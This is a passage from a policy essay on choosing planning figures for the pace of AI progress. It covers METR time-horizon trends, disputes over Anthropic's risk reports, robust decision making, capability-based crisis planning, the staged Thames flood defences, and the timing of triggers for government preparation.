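For planners who can't decide between the trends, the midpoint of 5.5 months is too long a doubling time. If each trend is equally likely, the average growth after a year is 5.6x, which corresponds to a doubling time of 4.8 months. Because growth compounds, the faster trend contributes more to the average.

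In August 2026 *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* still gave seven months for software and five months for cybersecurity, and didn't explain beside the software figure why it was chosen. The seven-month figure was out of date, but it probably did little harm there, because Fist, Khan and their colleagues had looked for measures worth adopting even if automated AI research proved unlikely. An agency that used the same figure to decide how long its tests would remain useful could make a serious mistake.

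Planning on a seven-month doubling time was defensible at the start of the year. In January one of the measure's creators at METR stood by the long-run trend of one doubling every six to seven months. A trend fitted to many years of models depends less on any single model. The recent speed-up might also have been temporary, because developers had been rapidly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning and couldn't keep up that pace.

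METR's Ajeya Cotra tried to allow for both possibilities. In a 14 January forecast, described in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she noted that the long-run trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the faster trend was real. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The seven-month and four-month trends lead to almost exactly those two values.

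Within weeks Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. That estimate alone was not enough to show that the forecast was too low, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The seven-month trend predicted 6.2 hours by then and the four-month trend 7.4, both inside the interval. Cotra relied more on individual results. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, and AI agents elsewhere had built a web browser and a compiler, though both had flaws. She guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

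Her January range was sensible for someone choosing between two known trends, but it left little room for a third, faster trend. An agency could have used her revised guess as a higher planning figure from February, without waiting for METR to build tasks long enough to confirm it.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Few organisations publish a planning figure, so critics seldom have an explicit one to attack. The nearest thing to a public dispute concerns Anthropic's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered little evidence of the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people answer such surveys unreliably. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research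 before automating it completely.

In the next report, in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI made its research significantly faster but didn't yet believe that AI had doubled its pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR compared the public report with the private version and other internal data and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported in November. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

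McCandlish's worry about giving competitors a roadmap explains why Anthropic kept the causes of the acceleration secret, but it is a less convincing reason to withhold its size, which Anthropic later let METR publish. The private figures implied 1.97x, so "less than a factor of 2" was accurate, but it would have been just as accurate at 1.1x. Two years at 1.1x would bring as much progress as 2.2 years at the earlier pace, while two years at 1.97x would bring as much as 3.9. An outside agency could therefore have read the statement correctly and still planned for far too little progress.

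### Why planners choose low figures

People tend to leave out what they can't quantify, as the IPCC did with ice flow. In AI, they often leave out future acceleration. METR says its own estimate could be too low because further automation of research may speed up progress again, according to the German translation of its report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. An agency that holds the pace at 1.9x for two years expects as much progress as 3.8 years would bring at the earlier pace. If the pace instead climbs steadily from 1.9x to 3x, the total is 4.9 years. An agency that leaves out the acceleration because it can't tell how fast the pace will climb is assuming that the pace won't climb at all.

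Relying on public models has a similar effect. When METR added Anthropic's unreleased models to the data, the multiplier rose from about 1.7x to 1.9x. Over two years, that difference amounts to nearly five months of progress at the earlier pace. It matters most to agencies worried about how companies use AI internally, since staff may use a model for months before its public release.

Waiting for confirmation is tempting because it looks rigorous, and TEPCO chose to wait in 2008. The risk depends on how long confirmation takes. According to METR, the error bars on a model's time horizon have typically covered a factor of about two in each direction. Suppose two trends start from the same model, with the horizon doubling every four months on one and every seven months on the other. Error bars of that size stop overlapping when the trends differ by a factor of four, which takes about 19 months.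 By then, the horizon on the faster trend would have grown 25-fold. Fitting a line through many models distinguishes the trends sooner, but a planner who waits for the error bars to separate may get confirmation only after the time to prepare has passed.

Saving money is the least respectable reason to plan on a figure below the evidence. A future that fits the existing budget is the comfortable kind that Sarma and colleagues warn against. TEPCO's managers knew the price of a seawall before they asked for another study. A tight budget can be a good reason to buy less protection, but it isn't evidence of how high the water will rise. An agency that can afford to prepare only for 1.5x should keep 1.9x as its estimate and tell ministers how far short its preparations will fall.

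### What the planners can say in reply

Planners can fairly complain that critics judge them with hindsight. People remember the 15.7-metre calculation because a tsunami of about that height arrived, but few know how many other worrying calculations were made for plants where nothing happened. If engineers produce ten such estimates for every one that comes true, a company that pays for protection against all of them will waste most of its money. Critics should therefore judge a figure by what planners knew when they chose it, and count the warnings that came to nothing as well as those that came true.

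Noisy data is a weak reason to plan on a figure below the evidence. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of its four measures, but it couldn't fix a precise growth rate because several accelerating curves fitted the data well. A planner who can't tell whether the pace is 1.5x or 2.8x has reason to use a range, but no reason to use 1x, which is outside it. Zvi accepts that past observations are noisy and similarly concludes that a plan should work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027.

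The defence that a single model may be an outlier was much stronger. In April 2026 Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the earlier trend on Anthropic's index. Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only about 1 point above the trend, within the margin of error. Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos, so it couldn't show whether the frontier was still accelerating, but a planner had good reason to wait for the next large model. By November METR had seen several more, and this defence was much weaker.

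After METR put the time horizon of Mythos at sixteen hours, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, gave further reasons for caution in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. The figure covered only software tasks at a 50% success rate, and Mythos was close to the trend on the broader Epoch Capabilities Index. Marcus compared people who extended the curve indefinitely to parents who expect a baby to keep doubling its weight every few months until college.

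His objections are real reasons for a discount, and a planner who cites them has explained the gap. An agency worried about unreliable AI in hospitals could sensibly ignore a 50% horizon. But a stricter success rate mainly lowers the curve. If the 80% horizon also doubles every four months, the agency has more time before AI reaches a given ability, but it must keep up with the same pace. Exponential growth must stop eventually, but a planner can't infer from that whether it will stop within the next two years.

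Some accelerations are also false alarms. Todd shows that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Growth sped up largely because Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold a year compared with OpenAI's three- to fourfold, had become a bigger part of the total. A planner who extrapolated this acceleration would soon have expected faster growth than either company had achieved. An agency that reacts to every such signal will over-prepare and face the kind of costs British officials faced after swine flu, and people will take its next warning less seriously.

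### When the charge is fair

The accusation is fair if a planner could have answered yes to each of these questions on the day the figure was fixed, or at the last chance to revise it:

1. Had someone measured the quantity the plan depends on, or something close to it?
2. Was the planning figure below that measurement by more than the margin of error?
3. Did the planners fail to give a reason for the gap, such as a flaw in the measurement or the cost of preparing too much?

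The reason must also be strong enough to justify the whole gap. Doubts that would justify lowering 1.9x to 1.6x don't justify lowering it to 1x. A reason can also stop being valid, as the case for treating Mythos as an outlier did once more models had appeared.

| Figure | Evidence at the time | Reason for the lower figure | Is the charge fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEPCO: 6.1 metres | About 9 metres from the tsunami of 869; 15.7 metres from a hypothetical earthquake | Further study under way | Yes for 9 metres; disputed for 15.7 |
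| IPCC: up to 59 centimetres | Ice flow might add 10 to 20 centimetres or more | Stated beside the range | Not against the IPCC, but fair against anyone who used 59 centimetres as a ceiling |
| Greenblatt: 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026 | Later, at least 1.5x from Anthropic and 1.9x from METR | Doubt that AI had made whole companies much faster | Not for the forecast, but fair for a plan that still relied on it in November |
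| IFP: doubling every seven months | About four months for recent models | None given beside the figure | Yes, though its recommendations hardly depend on the number |
| Anthropic: less than 2x | 1.97x in the private report | Secrecy about the causes | Partly, because the statement was true but hid how close the company was to 2x |

A planner can answer the charge in advance by writing down the latest measurement, the planning figure and the reason for any difference between them. The testing agency might record that METR measured 1.9x, that it has staffed for 1.5x because it can hire contractors within a month, and that it will reconsider if contractors become scarce. A critic who still thought 1.5x was too low would have to dispute the agency's reasoning about contractors.

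## What can be prepared without agreeing on a figure?

An agency that has staffed for 1.5x and a critic who wants it to prepare for 10x can still agree on many measures. Both would want an up-to-date list of contacts at AI companies and a way to bring in extra testers quickly in an emergency. Some planning methods involve comparing plans to find such agreement before anyone settles on a forecast.

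### Starting with the plans

Governments usually rank threats by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those at the top of the list. Mengesha and colleagues object that even the most probable AI scenario is unlikely to unfold as predicted, so preparing only for that scenario is unwise.

In robust decision making, which researchers at RAND set out in the early 2000s, planners list their options, test each one across many possible futures, and look for what the failures have in common. They then revise the options and test them again. They ask how plausible a future is only after finding that a plan would fail in it.

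Suppose the testing agency compares two plans. Under a staffing plan, it employs enough people to keep up with progress at 3x the earlier pace. Under a contract plan, it employs enough for 2x and can call in outside testers who raise its capacity to 10x. The pace might be 2x, 3x, 5x or 10x, and the outside testers might take one, three or six months to arrive, which makes twelve futures. A plan fails if the backlog of untested progress ever exceeds six months' worth at the earlier pace.

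The staffing plan fails in all six futures at 5x and 10x, because the backlog never stops growing. Under the contract plan, the backlog when the testers arrive is (pace − 2) × months of delay:

| Pace | Testers arrive after 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3x | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 5x | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| 10x | 8 | 24 | 48 |

The contract plan fails in five futures, each time because the testers arrive too slowly for the pace, so the agency should improve the contract before it hires more staff. If it paid for a guarantee that testers would arrive within three weeks, the backlog would stay within the limit even at 10x (8 × 0.75 = 6). It would then test the new contract against futures in which the contractor breaks its promise or other agencies want the same people. Officials who disagree about the chance of 10x could all accept the guarantee if it were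 cheap, but they would have to debate that chance if it were expensive.

Unlike minimax regret, this method doesn't base the decision only on the most extreme futures. But the number of failures still depends on which futures the planners include. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that when planners don't weight the futures, their choice of which ones to include acts as the weighting.

### A trial with AI crises

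Capability-based planning applies similar reasoning to whole governments. Planners identify what a government would need to do in many different crises, then build the abilities that recur. Defence and homeland security planners already work this way, with mixed results. US officials derived a national list of capabilities from 15 scenarios, but 12 involved terrorism, which skewed the list.

To avoid such a bias, Mengesha and colleagues chose their AI scenarios for variety. They covered four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats involving AI, and cyber threats involving AI. For each kind, they picked three yes-or-no features and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. For loss of control, the features were whether access to the AI was concentrated, whether the harm was tangible, and whether AI had already improved itself.

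They then rated government capabilities, such as containing models already in use, against each scenario. Raters judged whether the capability was relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also scored its effectiveness and its side effects from one to three. Finally, the team compared five rules for setting priorities:

| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if it |
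|---|---|
| No-regret | helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | helps at least partly and has no substitute, in a scenario that threatens human survival |

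Most of the rules gave similar rankings, and mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly all of them. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilising institutions counted in only 4% of scenarios and containing deployed models ranked first with 32%. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if the pattern holds, a government could act before deciding how much risk to accept.

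However, the rankings agree partly because four of the rules count a capability even if it gives only partial help. The ranking changed under the one rule that demands more, so a government that cares mainly about stopping a crisis outright couldn't rely on the agreement among the other four.

The evidence is also thin. The team had time to rate only 13 of its 65 capabilities, and none had more than two ratings. Eight scenarios for each of four kinds of crisis should make 32, but the paper gives 28 for the full grid and 29 for another comparison. Mengesha and colleagues call the numbers illustrative and the ranking tentative. The ratings can't show how to divide a budget.

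A ranking can mislead when capabilities depend on one another. In some loss-of-control scenarios, raters judged 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable. If each of the 12 independently had a 90% chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be only 28%. A government that bought only the top three might be no safer in such a crisis. Still, two of the paper's suggestions need little money or agreement: choosing a lead institution for each kind of crisis, and checking which contacts with AI companies and foreign regulators would work in an emergency.

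### Raising London's flood defences in stages

Mengesha and colleagues leave open when a government should invest in each capability, a question British flood planners have worked on for London. The five-year review of their plan, the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), explains that they assumed a sea-level rise of 90 centimetres by 2100 but made the plan adaptable to 2.7 metres. They avoided paying at the outset for protection against the higher rise by raising the defences in stages and keeping several options open for the Thames Barrier, the movable gates that protect central London from storm tides.

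The planners fixed the height of each stage but allowed its date to change. If the sea rises faster than they expected, they build the same walls sooner. They monitor ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the walls and how often the Barrier closes. They check these against the plan every five years and revise the plan every ten.

In its ten-year review, the Environment Agency (2021) adopted a higher projection of sea level rise, 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100. The sea at Southend had risen by about 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990, compared with an average of 1.4 since 1911. The planners later brought forward the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the Barrier from 2065 to 2050, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

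The planners also brought forward the deadline for deciding how to upgrade or replace the Barrier, from 2050 to 2040, because they had concluded that planning and approval would take longer than they had allowed. London would still need the upgrade or replacement by 2070. So a decision can become urgent even when the forecast hasn't changed, because the response will take longer than people thought.

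Keeping options open costs money. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options for the Barrier. Until the agency chooses one, it needs rights to the land for all seven, along an estuary where land is in very high demand. The agency considers barriers with locks and a second set of gates too expensive to justify on current projections, but expects to need one by 2120. It can postpone building one without ruling it out.

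An AI agency could set the deadline for each preparation by AI capability instead of by calendar date. Suppose a secure laboratory takes 18 months to build and must be ready when the time horizon reaches one working month. That would happen about 36 months after Claude Opus 4.5 if the horizon doubles every seven months, and about 20 months after if it doubles every four. The agency would have to start building by month 18 on the slower trend and by month 2 on the faster one. If already having a site and permits cut construction to six months, the agency could wait until month 14 even on the faster trend.

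The comparison with London is limited because AI could change a lot between five-yearly reviews. At the recent rate, the Thames rises less than two centimetres in that time, whereas AI advancing at twice its earlier pace would make what was previously ten years' worth of progress.

### Triggers for AI

Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers: AI completing multi-week software projects alone, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would give planners who assume slow progress a reason to reconsider. The second may happen soon. If Claude's share of Anthropic's research kept rising as fast as it did between early 2026 and August, it would reach half in about spring 2027, and an agency that checked every August would find out months late. Sarma and colleagues also warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities arrive in the late 2020s.

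The 50% trigger also needs a more exact definition. Half of AI research could mean half the tasks, half the working hours or half the experiments. The companies also own most of the data needed to measure it. Even a clear result would be open to interpretation, because companies may need more automation just to maintain their current pace.

Sarma and colleagues are wary of making such triggers automatic. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests meant to stay difficult for years, yet no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. People disagree about what a milestone means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. Sarma and colleagues therefore prefer to use indicators for regular assessment, without committing to a response in advance.

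Discussion before acting is sensible for drastic measures, but it takes time. An agency could let a trigger automatically start cheap, reversible steps, such as calling a meeting or putting contractors on notice, and let officials decide whether to take expensive ones.

Different policies also need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI can demonstrably do, even before its release, because an unreleased model can already be dangerous. Help for workers can start when jobs are lost and wages fall. But governments need years to pass laws and set up programmes for better unemployment insurance and retraining, so they have to have these in place before the trigger is reached.

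### Measures worth having at any pace

Low-regret measures need no trigger, because a government can justify them today. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, the full version of the Institute for Progress's 23 recommendations, propose that a measure should meet five criteria:

1. It targets only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
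2. It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
3. It costs little, or has clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its dangers prove unlikely.
4. It doesn't systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. It doesn't create a regulatory system that people are likely to misuse.

A measure that meets these criteria should be worthwhile if progress is slow. But the criteria don't cover whether it would be ready in time if progress were fast, and the recommendations differ greatly in that respect.

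One option, which Fist and colleagues propose, is to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year. An earlier proposal from the institute paired that budget with 184 staff. If progress is slow, those staff will still have tested models and advised other departments. At 10x, they would soon fall behind. The proposals by Fist and colleagues to place staff inside AI companies and give the centre a direct line to a senior official are more robust, since they would save time at any pace.

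Defences against biological attack would be useful whether AI stalls or advances quickly, provided the government starts building them now. Fist and colleagues propose spending $80 million a year on a system that finds new pathogens by genetic sequencing. They also want larger stockpiles of respirators and medicines. These would help in a natural pandemic even if AI stalled. If AI advanced quickly, it would probably help attackers more than defenders, because attackers mostly lack knowledge while defenders need factories and equipment. A government that waited until the danger was obvious would then start building its defences too late.

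New power lines would help mainly if AI progress is slow. They take about ten years to plan, permit and build in the United States, and at 3x, AI would make thirty years' worth of progress in that time. Fist and colleagues want to speed up permits, partly to preserve America's lead in computing power. The country may need the electricity anyway, but the lines would do little to prepare it for a jump in 2028. More electricity for data centres could also speed up AI.

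Slow projects can still be worth starting. In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord gives about a one in five chance that AI will transform the world within five years. A five-year project that would be useless after that transformation therefore has about a four in five chance of finishing in time. Ord also advises governments to put more effort into planning for early arrival than its probability alone would suggest, because they will be least prepared then.

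Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, argue more broadly for building the capacity to regulate before anyone knows which rules are needed. They favour reporting requirements, whistleblower protections and legal definitions that officials can update quickly, and they expect these to cost mainly public money and burden companies very little. This is a strong argument for gathering information. But they conclude that virtually anything that improves the odds even slightly would be worth its cost, which is the kind of reasoning Sarma and colleagues warn against. They also give too little weight to the danger that a later government will misuse the powers an earlier one created.

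### Why planners still have to assume a speed

A trigger is useful only if the agency can notice it and respond before the harm occurs:

detection time + response time < time to harm

The time until harm depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose the agency sets its trigger at a level of ability from which AI, at its earlier pace, would take twelve months to become dangerous. The agency needs two months to confirm that a model has reached the trigger and six more to put safeguards in place, for a total of eight months.

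| Pace | Time from trigger to danger | Time the agency needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 12 months | 8 months | Ready 4 months early |
| 1.5x | 8 months | 8 months | No margin |
| 1.9x | 6.3 months | 8 months | 1.7 months late |
| 3x | 4 months | 8 months | 4 months late |
| 10x | 1.2 months | 8 months | 6.8 months late |

If the agency notices the trigger immediately, the six-month response is quick enough at 1x but too slow at 3x or at the pace METR measured at Anthropic. METR's study came thirteen months after Anthropic's acceleration began, and an agency that took that long to notice its trigger would be too late even at 1x.

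The agency could respond faster by signing contracts and obtaining legal powers in advance. This might cut the response from six months to one, and the plan would then work at any pace below 4x. The agency could also set the trigger earlier. At 3x, an eight-month process covers as much progress as 24 months at the earlier pace, so the trigger must be at least that far ahead of the danger. At 10x, it must be at least 80 months ahead. If AI has already passed the trigger point, the agency should start work at once.

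Progress may also speed up after the trigger. If the pace rises steadily from 1x to 3x over the agency's eight months, AI becomes dangerous after about six and a half. An agency that measured 1x on the day of the trigger would have expected to finish with four months to spare. A capability jump can leave even less time. If one new model brings an extra six months of progress, as Mythos did by one estimate, only six months remain at 1x, and the agency needs eight. If a model brings an extra twelve, AI reaches the trigger and becomes dangerous at the same time, and only safeguards already in place can help.

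American cyber defence may already face this problem. In August, Fist and colleagues estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to widely deploy models as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026, which left about four months to prepare. They recommend a national effort to find and patch flaws in open-source software, which would take three years. The work can't be finished in time, but the first four months would still be valuable because each patch helps by itself, whereas a secure laboratory protects nothing when it is half-built.

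The trial by Mengesha and colleagues also relied on assumptions about speed, because raters had to judge whether a government could improvise each capability within the scenario's timescale. A government would have been able to improvise fewer capabilities in a faster scenario.

Planners can postpone the argument about speed by calculating the fastest pace at which their plan would still work:

fastest pace = (earlier progress between trigger and danger) ÷ (detection time + response time)

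In the example, the limit is 12 ÷ 8, or 1.5x. The agency can publish it without predicting the pace. A critic who expects 3x can then see which delays the agency would have to shorten. But someone still has to decide whether a plan that fails above 1.5x is good enough.
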